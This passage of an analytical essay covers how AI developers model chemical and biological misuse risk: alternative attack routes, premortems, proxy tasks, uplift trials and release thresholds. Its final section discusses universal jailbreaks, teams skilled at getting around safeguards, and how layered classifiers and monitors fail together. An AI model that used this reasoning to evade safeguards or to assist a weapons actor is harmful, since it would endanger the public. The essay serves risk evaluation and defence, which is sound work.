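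Developers' exclusion of conventional attacks is partly deliberate, because their frameworks cover only extreme outcomes. However, some conventional attacks would kill more than 50 people, which is enough to meet OpenAI's newer definition of serious harm. Weighing threats by probability might not reverse the priorities. On Righetti's figures, a 0.15% annual chance amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is not obviously less than the toll Brobst describes. To compare the two threats properly, a developer would need to know how many deaths AI might add to each. Brobst gives examples of terrorists using AI but doesn't estimate how many deaths it might add.

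### When the actor can change routes

In a hypothetical example, two routes lead to the same outcome. Route 1 consists of stages A, B, C and D, and Route 2 of stages A, E, C and F. A new model helps with B, E and F. A team watching only Route 1 would notice the help with B but miss the help with E and F.

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
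| Route 1 without the model | A: 50% | B: 20% | C: 50% | D: 40% | 2% |
| Route 1 with the model | A: 50% | B: 40% | C: 50% | D: 40% | 4% |
| Route 2 without the model | A: 50% | E: 10% | C: 50% | F: 20% | 0.5% |
| Route 2 with the model | A: 50% | E: 50% | C: 50% | F: 60% | 7.5% |

A team that watches only Route 1 would correctly report that the model doubles that route's chance of success. But an actor who can choose between the routes would take Route 1 without the model, for a 2% chance of success, and Route 2 with the model, for a 7.5% chance. The model makes the actor's best chance 3.75 times as high. The team may once have had a good reason to leave out Route 2, since without the model it was a quarter as likely to succeed as Route 1.

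The team could then choose the wrong safeguard. If it stops the model from helping with B, Route 1 returns to 2% and the problem looks solved on the team's own figures, but the actor still has a 7.5% chance by Route 2. If the team instead stops the model from helping with E, the chance at that stage returns to 10% and Route 2 falls to 1.5%, which leaves Route 1, at 4%, as the actor's best option.

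Route 2 became dangerous because the model helped at two stages. Help with E alone would have raised its chance from 0.5% to 2.5%, and help with F alone to 1.5%. Those gains total 3 percentage points, but help with both stages adds 7. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that in real attacks, no single technical step blocks every attempt. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before. Removing several of these obstacles can multiply the risk.

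The example assumes that each percentage is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones, that the actor makes only one attempt, and that the actor knows which route is better. An actor who did not know about Route 2 would stay on Route 1, and the team's report of a doubling would be right. If the actor chose between the routes at random, the average chance of success would rise from 1.25% to 5.75%, or 4.6 times. Companies should therefore consider whether the model would tell the actor about the better route.

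In practice, nobody knows the chance of success at each stage. If the true figure for F with the model were 30% instead of 60%, Route 2 would have a 3.75% chance and Route 1 would be slightly more likely to succeed. An analyst could easily be wrong by that much. A team cannot use this example to judge which route is more dangerous, but it shows why a team should estimate more than one and reassess any route it has dismissed whenever a model improves.

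### Procedures for finding other routes

The best time to prevent fixation is before anyone has described a route. The project's leader gives two or three small teams the same outcome and the same description of the actor, but no pathway, and asks them to work separately. Each team writes down at least three routes, with a rough probability for every stage, then signs and dates its list. The teams meet only after all the lists are signed. They should spend most of the meeting on routes that only one team found, since a single team could easily have missed them. The teams also need different backgrounds, because three groups of virologists may all come up with the same route.

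The next step is a key assumptions check, which Artner and colleagues define as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning. The team should look for assumptions that make one route seem better than the others. For each one, it should record why it believes the assumption, what would show it to be false, and which route the actor would choose if it were false. In the example, the analysts may have given E a 10% chance because they assumed that the group would not recruit a specialist. If a specialist raised E's chance to 50%, Route 2 would have a 2.5% chance and be the better option even without help from a model.

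In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Threat modellers can imagine that, two years after a model's release, someone has used the model in an attack by a route the team dismissed or never listed. Everyone spends ten minutes alone writing down how this happened. The leader then asks each person in turn for one explanation, starting with the most junior, and continues until nobody has any left. Finally, the team decides which explanations need their own scenarios.

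Researchers have tested premortems on other kinds of plan. *Improving Planning* describes an experiment in which teams of army cadets, 52 in all, completed six timed field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation than teams that used a standard military method, and they took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task. Those who used a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than those who imagined a worst case, so the format may matter less than getting people to think about failure at all.

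Premortems also affect confidence. In *The premortem*, Collins summarises an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. But once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A threat modelling team might leave a premortem too sure that it has thought of everything. It can guard against this by recording the routes it found and waiting until a later meeting to judge how complete the list is.

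A more forceful method is to rule out the favoured path and plan again:

1. The leader describes the actor, the outcome and the favoured route, then declares that route impossible for this exercise.
2. The experts work out how the same actor would now pursue the same outcome.
3. The leader rules out the best of the new routes and the experts try again.
4. They stop when every remaining suggestion would need a different actor, or when two rounds in a row produce nothing plausible.
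5. The team estimates the stages of each new route with and without the model, and compares them with the original.

The argument for this exercise is that it gives people who already have a good answer a reason to look for another. It also asks everyone to work on the alternatives, whereas a devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue against the group) leaves the others free to defend their original view.

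Teams can also rotate their experts. Someone who has spent two years on one route has probably stopped noticing its assumptions, and a newcomer may ask why the actor would do it that way. But each move takes time and exposes sensitive details to one more person. A reasonable compromise is to leave each scenario with its owner and bring in a different reviewer for each revision. The case for rotation, like the case for the exercise in which the leader rules out a route, is based more on common sense than on experiments.

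### Whether structured techniques work

Key assumptions checks and premortems are structured analytic techniques, which break an analyst's reasoning into explicit steps to reduce bias and let others check it. American intelligence agencies adopted these techniques much more widely after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved their analysis.

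The few studies they found had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two controlled experiments reported in 2000 and made little difference in the other. Academic studies found that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and can even increase their confidence in their initial view. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to consider several possible futures, not to predict which will happen. Threat modellers can make the same defence only if they do not treat a scenario as more probable because it is vivid and detailed.

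Artner and colleagues also ran a small pilot study of American intelligence reports. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others. This is encouraging because a team fixated on a single path needs that breadth. But the sample was small, and because the techniques were not assigned at random, the analysts who used them may already have been more open to alternatives.

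A more rigorous experiment tested one of the best-known techniques, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts who use it make a table rating how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the technique, after training in it, or to work however they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate.

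The researchers reduced the errors much more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards to be consistent with one another and then averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. Threat modellers can do something similar. Suppose an expert estimates the chances that an actor would choose each of four routes at 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The actor can choose only one, but these figures add up to 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives about 33%, 27%, 20% and 20%. The team can then average the corrected figures of several experts, once it has checked that they all had the same actor in mind.

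This evidence comes from a task with a right answer, which the researchers could calculate from information they gave the analysts. The analysts had worked in intelligence for only 14 months on average. Threat modellers, by contrast, rarely learn whether they were right. Their list of four routes may also leave out a fifth, and scaling the probabilities to total 100% would then hide the gap. Giving an "other" category its own probability would make the gap visible.

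Experts still disagree about the value of these techniques. Mandel and colleagues reject the conclusion of Coulthart's 2017 review that the evidence for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is highly credible. Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, points out that countries and agencies teach and apply the techniques differently, so a result for one version may not hold for another. The evidence gives a team some reason to use the techniques to list more routes, but very little reason to trust its estimates more as a result.

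### Looking for shared bottlenecks

No team can list every route, but different routes often pass through the same stage. Making that stage harder makes all of those routes harder, possibly including some that nobody has thought of. Meta applies this reasoning to loss of control. It found that many pathways to such a disaster involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it concentrates on two abilities that would have to fail: understanding a system before deployment and overseeing it in operation.

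To apply the method to weapons misuse, a team can make a table with a row for each route and a column for each stage, and mark which routes use which stages. It then changes one stage at a time and recalculates the actor's best option. In the two-route example, with the model available, the results are:

| Change | Route 1 | Route 2 | Actor's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
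| The model gives no help with B | 2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The model gives no help with E | 4% | 1.5% | 4% |
| The model gives no help with F | 4% | 2.5% | 4% |
| The model gives no help with B or E | 2% | 1.5% | 2% |
| C becomes half as likely to succeed | 2% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Both routes use C, so a measure that affects C reduces both. Such a measure lowers the actor's best option slightly more than blocking the model's help with E, even though C was never the hardest stage. The largest reduction in the table comes from blocking help with both B and E, which a team that looked at only one route could not have discovered. It returns the actor's best option to 2%, the same as without the model.

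The model does not help with C, so its developer cannot make C harder by changing the model. A government, a supplier or the police may have to do that instead, and the developer would help most by telling them about C. This differs importantly from loss of control, where Meta itself runs the mechanisms that matter.

Two stages with the same name may also present different obstacles. Avoiding detection, for example, is a different task for a lone amateur than for a state that controls its own police. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but will not by themselves slow down a sophisticated state, which may be easier to deter through early detection and by working out who was responsible. Before calling a stage shared, analysts should therefore ask whether one measure would hinder every actor who reaches it.

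A team can also become fixated on a bottleneck. If it puts all its effort into C, it may overlook a new route around C that a model might make possible. Guerra and her colleagues propose nine layers of defence across the whole pathway, because an attacker may get around any one of them. Their strategy concentrates on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, as she explained on a podcast by RAND (2026). That focus is reasonable for one strategy, but developers should not assume that the strategy would work equally well against a smaller attack with a weapon that does not spread.

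### Whole pathways or separate stages

Evaluators who avoid fixating on one end-to-end path still need end-to-end analysis. Testing as many separate stages as possible can't replace it, because the whole attempt can fail even when each stage looks easy. If a pathway has eight stages and an actor has an 80% chance at each, the chance of completing all eight is only 17%. An evaluator who reported that a typical actor "usually succeeds" at every stage would be right, but would give readers the wrong impression of the actor's overall chance of success.

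Stages may also fail to fit together. An amateur copying the secret sauce might identify the ingredients, work out the proportions for a spoonful, and know how to bottle a thousand jars, but find that the cooking method does not work in a large pan. Or each of the four stages might take a month when the amateur has only three months in total. Tests that give each participant a fresh start and perfect materials do not reveal these problems.

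Separate tests can also make an attempt look harder than it is. Suppose half of one group passes a test of one stage and half of another group passes a test of the next. Multiplying the results gives an estimate that 25% of people can do both. But if the people who can do the first stage are the same people who can do the second, the true figure is 50%.

Meta therefore says that its threat scenarios "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways toward an outcome". But Guerra, who worked on evaluating AI models for the US government before joining RAND, says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk". An attacker would face technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole pathway, and researchers cannot easily tell which a model would lower. In her view, teams have to rely on "snapshots" of where and how a model could help.

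Statistics support her view. Suppose researchers wanted to detect the rise from 2% to 4% on Route 1 by having people attempt a harmless equivalent of the whole route. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they would need more than 1,100 attempts with the model and as many without it. To detect the rise from 20% to 40% at stage B alone, they would need about 80 attempts with the model and 80 without it. Like role-play, such trials could not realistically test motivation.

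Meta's aim of covering whole pathways is still a good one for analysis, if not for testing. Meta says only that its scenarios "endeavor" to do this, and it acknowledges that the pathways are often extremely complex and involve much besides the model. Guerra wants defences along the entire pathway, which nobody could plan without some idea of the whole. A team can follow both by analysing complete pathways on paper and testing the stages that matter most. It can then use a few longer exercises to check the transitions between stages, for example by making participants start stage C with whatever they produced at stage B. If many get stuck there, the team has found an obstacle that separate tests would have missed.

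### Dividing effort between breadth and depth

A team with limited time must decide how many routes to consider and how closely to study each. Breadth matters under Meta's rules, for example, because a model reaches the company's "high" risk level if its release could substantially contribute to any one threat scenario. A team that neglects a single route could therefore miss that a model has reached this level. Depth matters because a shallow estimate may be little better than a guess. Righetti's narrow scope allowed him to combine case studies, interviews and forecasts, and to show which assumptions accounted for the experts' disagreements, but he could hardly have done this for twenty pathways at once.

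A team can begin with a quick look at every scenario in the library. For each, an analyst writes down the stages, a low and a high estimate for each stage, and where the model might help. The team then chooses what to study closely based on which uncertainties could change a decision. In the example, suppose analysts think the chance at B with the model is between 30% and 50%, and at F between 20% and 60%. Route 1 then has a chance of between 3% and 5%, and Route 2 of between 2.5% and 7.5%. If the company would require a new safeguard at 6%, only the uncertainty at F could change that decision, so the team should study F next, even though it has a better test for B.

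A team with sixteen scenarios and sixty working days might spend sixteen days on the quick look, thirty-two on studying two routes in depth, and twelve on premortems and other searches for new routes. These proportions are a matter of judgement. A team that has just started its library should spend more time on breadth, but depth should get more if the team must advise on a release next month and already knows which route comes closest to a threshold.

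Of the two routes the team studies closely, one should be the route that currently looks most dangerous and the other a route it has never studied closely. Otherwise the team may choose the same scenario every time, because that is the one it knows best and can always ask more questions about. The team should repeat the quick look for each major new model, paying particular attention to routes it has dismissed because two or more stages seemed too hard. It should also tell executives how it spent its time, for example "We studied two of our sixteen scenarios in depth", because they could more easily mistake a single percentage for a judgement about the whole threat.

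## Turning scenarios into tests and release decisions

Once a team has chosen which scenarios to study closely, evaluators need something they can measure. Scenario 12, which describes an invented group of three people with $30,000 and five months, is specific enough to follow through to a release decision. The group works through stages A to E towards outcome X and usually fails at D because it cannot tell why its attempts go wrong. The team wants to know whether a new model would change that.

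### Choosing stages and proxy tasks

The team can leave stages A, C and E out of its tests. The group hardly needs help at A, and the team doubts that a model could get the group into the facility at C or keep it from being noticed at E. That leaves B and D, and the team should start with D because it is the bottleneck.

This saves months of work, but the estimates for A, C and E remain opinions. If the model were good at helping the group avoid attention, nobody would find out. A specialist can reduce this risk by spending a day questioning the model about the untested stages and reporting anything unexpected.

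Developers cannot let volunteers attempt D itself, so evaluators need a proxy task. Suppose they ask participants to work out from a written account why a batch of cheese went wrong. This is a good proxy only if it is hard for the same reasons as D. For example, several faults might produce the same symptom, the useful advice might be scattered or unwritten, and a wrong diagnosis might sound plausible. If a popular website lists every common fault in cheese, people will manage without a model, and the test will understate how much the model would help with D. If the model has learned from thousands of cheese-makers' discussions but knows little about D, the test will overstate how much it would help.

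Specialists who know what D involves can compare it with several possible proxies without telling the evaluators what D is. They can then pick one task that seems easier than D and one that seems harder. If the model helps people with both, it would probably help with D too. If it helps only with the easier one, the team still won't know whether it would help with D.

Evaluators also decide how closely the task should resemble practical work. An evaluator can put written questions to every new model in an afternoon, but these measure the model's knowledge, not what a beginner could do with it. A written plan shows whether people can use the model's advice to organise a whole attempt, but not whether the plan would work. Hands-on trials come closest to the real stage, but they take months and cover only a few tasks.

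### Setting the baseline and choosing participants

Scenario 12 compares access to the model with access to the internet but no general-purpose AI. This baseline is getting harder to create, since search engines now display AI-written answers and most participants have a chatbot on their phones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or get advice from participants who have the model.

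Cheating by the control group makes uplift look smaller. Suppose 10% of people succeed at the proxy task without the model and 30% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, its success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the two groups apart, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating.

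The participants should have the actor's level of skill, but evaluators cannot recruit people who share the actor's aim. Students may give up where a determined group would persist, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that proper incentives can greatly affect performance. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might gain little from it at first but succeed after six months of learning. Developers need to know how well people will use a model for as long as it is available, and a trial measures only how well they use it at the time.

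Cost also limits how closely a test can match the scenario. If the true success rate is 10% without the model and 30% with it, evaluators need about 62 attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using groups of three, as in the scenario, would take about 372 people, so evaluators will probably test individuals. Those tests won't show what the three would gain by pooling ideas or lose by arguing.

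### An early exercise with written plans

The best-known early test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how RAND assigned twelve teams of three researchers to four fictional groups, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each group, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

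Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then heard from those who had given the lowest and highest scores before giving their final ones. The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, which pulls the total down if either is weak, so strong biology could not make up for an unworkable operation.

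Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three (p = 0.64). None of the plans was close to good enough to carry out. The researchers concluded that models at the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

That conclusion was too strong for an exercise with only twelve teams. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also acknowledged that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model. An extra team with experience in getting around models' safeguards earned the highest score, but mostly by reading the scientific literature. Fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that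 tended to lower scores.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users used the internet instead. The exercise therefore measured the model's knowledge and its refusals together. Evaluators now usually need to measure these separately, because the model is still just as capable if someone later finds a way around its refusals.

### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Two studies published in February 2026 got very different results with models from about the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

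After statistical adjustment, the novices' accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracies. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

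The exception among the eight sets was a long task for which the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. Novices without models did about as well on it as those with them. The researchers suspect that models would have helped mainly by finding that paper. A scenario whose actor already has the right documents should therefore assume less uplift than one whose actor has to search for them.

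Laboratory work gave a much less worrying result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and assessors judged their work without knowing who had access to the models.

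Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not establish whether models helped. The ratio of the two completion rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect the effect.

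Partial progress gave more information. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although they did not complete significantly more tasks overall. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they planned to report. A team assessing Scenario 12 would still want to know about steps as well as completions, because a group with months to spare can keep trying from wherever it gets stuck.

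The gap between the two studies suggests that results on proxy tasks can mislead. Models greatly improved people's answers in the computer study but made little measurable difference in the laboratory, where people also had to handle equipment, choose materials and notice their own mistakes. Participants in both groups of the laboratory study rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different tasks and participants. Even so, an evaluator who had run only the computer study might have greatly overestimated how much these models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

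The laboratory result shows what novices did with the models of mid-2025 after four hours of training in how to use them, so it offers no reassurance about models released in 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people could gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them. The novices were also badly overconfident, and those who had used a model and felt completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. An actor who couldn't tell good advice from bad might lose weeks at D to a confident mistake.

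In some scenarios, the AI does much of the work itself and gives a person little advice. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work with specialised biological software. They found that agents could manage the initial interactions, which might lower the expertise a person needs, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can also design things with such software. The finding is a reason to include early steps, such as choosing and starting a program, in a test plan, but not to assume that an agent could complete the later ones.

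### Small samples and changing models

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, six of which concerned biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of the median size would be large enough to detect a large effect on a task that many people complete, but too small to detect an effect on a rare success, such as finishing all of Scenario 12. Only one of the researchers worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside these companies.

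*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, and that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for them because regulators and designers do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. A detailed description is more useful than a p-value from ten people, and it can reveal why someone failed. But a company about to release a model does need that answer, and without a rule fixed beforehand, its executives can find support for either choice in a long description.

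Models can also change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, though only 11% of participants used it. A developer testing its own model can avoid this by using the same version for the whole trial. It should test that version without safeguards to measure capability, and separately test the version it plans to release.

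A model frozen for a trial still goes out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests repeating uplift studies only after significant advances in capability, because they take so much time. This is reasonable if the developer can recognise such an advance without running another study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting the performance of people alone, the model alone, and the two together. An evaluator can repeat the model-alone test for every new model. If the score on the cheese problems jumps from 40% to 80%, the developer should assume that the old uplift figure is too low until it can run another trial.

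### Combining the results

Suppose the evaluators test 60 people with the model and 60 without it. Six succeed without it (10%) and fifteen with it (25%). The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28.

The team replaces the experts' guesses for D with these figures and keeps the estimates for the other stages. If the group has time for five independent attempts at D, its chance of achieving X is about 9% without the model and 25% with it. The confidence interval for the model-assisted success rate per attempt at D is roughly 12% to 38%, which would put the group's chance of achieving X with the model between 15% and 29%.

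That range accounts only for sampling error. Suppose the specialists think that only half of the people who can diagnose a failed cheese could diagnose a failure at D. The chances become about 5% without the model and 16% with it, and the uplift shrinks from 16 percentage points to 11. The discount makes the actor look less dangerous, but the model still roughly triples the chance. The team should show executives both calculations and explain which assumption differs between them.

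The team should also put its judgement into words. In this case it might write: "The model probably makes this group about three times as likely to succeed, almost entirely by helping at D and B. Our confidence is low because we have not shown that cheese-making resembles D." An executive can act on that, and a reviewer can see what to challenge. A score of 25% alone would not show that four of the five stages still rest on opinion. The score also applies to only one route, and the actor might have a better one.

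### A decision rule written in advance

In July 2026 researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much more exact definition of the "non-subject matter expert" in Amazon's policy. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out Threshold Exceedance Criteria for who takes part in the evaluation, what the attack plans cover, and how much improvement counts as exceeding the threshold.

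Their actor has limited relevant education. For chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants must have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a degree in the subject. Nuclear scenarios have no minimum. The researchers exclude complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice, and experts because they could manage without it. These criteria suit a policy about non-experts, but they leave out experts whom a model might help to do something new.

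The baseline is an ordinary search engine. One group plans with the model from the start, and another plans without it. A third group plans without the model on the first day and revises its plans with the model on the second. This lets the researchers measure both "generative" uplift (help with writing a plan from scratch) and "revisionist" uplift (help with improving an existing one).

Technical and operational experts then score the plans without knowing who used the model. They rate each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so that one failure doesn't lower every later score. At least two technical and two operational experts read each plan, and another joins them if they disagree too much.

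For the model to provide "material uplift", at least one measure must improve in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures tested, and must equal at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0% to 100%, that is 10 percentage points. The model must also meet three supporting criteria:

- experts rate its instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in at least 10% of cases
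- it gives interactive technical instruction in more than 70% of them
- the plans seem reliable enough by comparison with historical attempts

The researchers applied the rule to an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants and 67 experts. The reliability thresholds are in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate of successful delivery | Experts' estimate of mass casualties |
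|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The model gave expert-level instruction often enough to meet the threshold in all four domains, but showed material uplift in only one. In response to the radiological result, the developers trained the model further and updated the moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when they retested it, but they give no figures for the second test.

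The framework's main strength is that it fixes the rule beforehand, but some of its thresholds are questionable. The reliability thresholds are based on how often past plots led to an attack or to many casualties, and only 42 radiological plots had enough information to be included. A chemical plan with a 23% chance of delivery would fall well short of its threshold, while a radiological plan with a 7% chance would pass. The criterion also doesn't compare these plans with plans written without the model, so it cannot show that the model was responsible for the result.

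In the revision test, participants had four extra hours on the second day, but no group used that time to revise without the model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from taking another look at the plan rather than from the model. Adding a fourth group that revised with a search engine would solve this problem.

The researchers also seem to depart from their own rule, which requires both generative and revisionist uplift. They report significant generative uplift for radiological plans but describe no matching revisionist uplift. If they counted the generative result alone, they were more cautious than their rule, which is the safer way to err. But a rule that evaluators interpret after seeing the results loses some of the benefit of having been written in advance.

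A fixed margin can miss large relative changes. Experts had estimated that, with only one attempt at D, a model would raise Scenario 12's overall chance of success from 2% to 10%. That is a fivefold increase but only 8 percentage points, so it would not count as material. Scoring each stage separately largely avoids the problem, since the improvement at D alone is big enough to count as material.

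### From findings to thresholds

A company then has to compare the finding with its own thresholds. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main levels for serious risk, but they divide the risks differently. The table paraphrases the levels that apply to chemical and biological weapons.

| Level | Actor | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: high | The actor in the threat scenario | "Substantially contribute" to the scenario |
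| Meta: critical | The actor in the threat scenario | "Uniquely enable" the scenario |
| OpenAI: High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, beyond tools available in 2021, with creating a known threat |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help with known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
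| Anthropic: CB-2 | Stronger actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |

Meta distinguishes its two levels by how much the scenario depends on the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic raise the level mainly for more skilled actors and more dangerous weapons. A model that greatly increased a beginner's chances of developing a known weapon might therefore be Critical at Meta but only High at OpenAI.

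The classification of Scenario 12 depends heavily on how the thresholds are worded. If X involves a known type of weapon, the rise from 9% to 25% could well place the model at Meta's "high" level, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1. It is hard to say that the model "uniquely enables" the attack, because the group sometimes succeeds without it, but an analyst who believed the lower estimate of 5% might argue that the group had no realistic chance before. None of the companies states a percentage at which help becomes "substantial", "meaningful" or "significant", so two careful teams could classify the same result differently.

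They could also disagree about what to do when a test is inconclusive. The invented trial at D has a p-value of about 0.03. If the evaluators had also tested B, the correction for two comparisons would require a value below 0.025, and a rule like that of Gupta and colleagues would find no material uplift. Such a rule favours release when a study is small and imprecise. A company that must be able to rule out dangerous help would favour caution on the same data, because the confidence interval includes an uplift of 28 percentage points.

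Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken the cautious approach in biology. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, the third tier of safeguards in its policy at the time, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Astra's Critical rating is for cyberattacks only.

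Anthropic's more recent judgement about CB-2 is harder to interpret. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true if the help falls short of what someone would need for a novel weapon of exceptional destructiveness. The judgement then depends heavily on how Anthropic separates novel weapons from known ones, and outsiders need the scenario behind that distinction to judge whether it is sound.

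### Estimating residual risk

A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but it must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. To do this, the team returns to the same scenarios and asks what the actor would do when faced with the safeguards.

In Scenario 12, the group could try to get around them, switch to another model, or continue without help. Suppose the team estimates a 20% chance that the group gets around the safeguards and receives everything the unprotected model could offer. Its overall chance of success is then

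(0.2 × 25%) + (0.8 × 9%) ≈ 12%

This compares with 9% without the model and 25% with an unprotected one, so the safeguards remove about four fifths of the uplift. However, if a rival's unprotected model would raise the group's chance to 20%, the group could use that model instead. The developer's safeguards would still keep its own model from adding to the danger, but they would do little to make the public safer.

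The 20% figure depends on both kinds of red teaming. Threat modellers specify how much skill, time and money the group has for getting around safeguards, and testers try to do it within those limits. Evidence from ordinary users is a poor substitute. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but they were answering benchmark questions and facing the safeguards of 2025. Rerunning an uplift trial with safeguards switched on, as Gupta and colleagues did, is useful, but participants may not try as hard to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would.

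Anthropic's 2025 report on activating ASL-3 shows how a threat model can shape safeguards. The company's scenarios required sustained help over many steps, so it concentrated on preventing extended assistance with a weapons project rather than blocking every isolated fact. It was particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. One of these could restore the model's help at both B and D, whereas a jailbreak that worked for a single question would leave the group stuck again at its next failure. Anthropic combined classifiers that check conversations in real time with later monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and rapid repairs.

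Several layers are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. A classifier that misses 20% of dangerous conversations and later monitoring that misses half would together miss 10% if their failures were independent. But if the same wording evades both, nearly the full 20% will get through. Monitoring also needs time to work. If a group returns to the model after each failed attempt at D, an alert within a week could lead to a ban before the next one, but the same alert would be useless against someone who needed only one answer.

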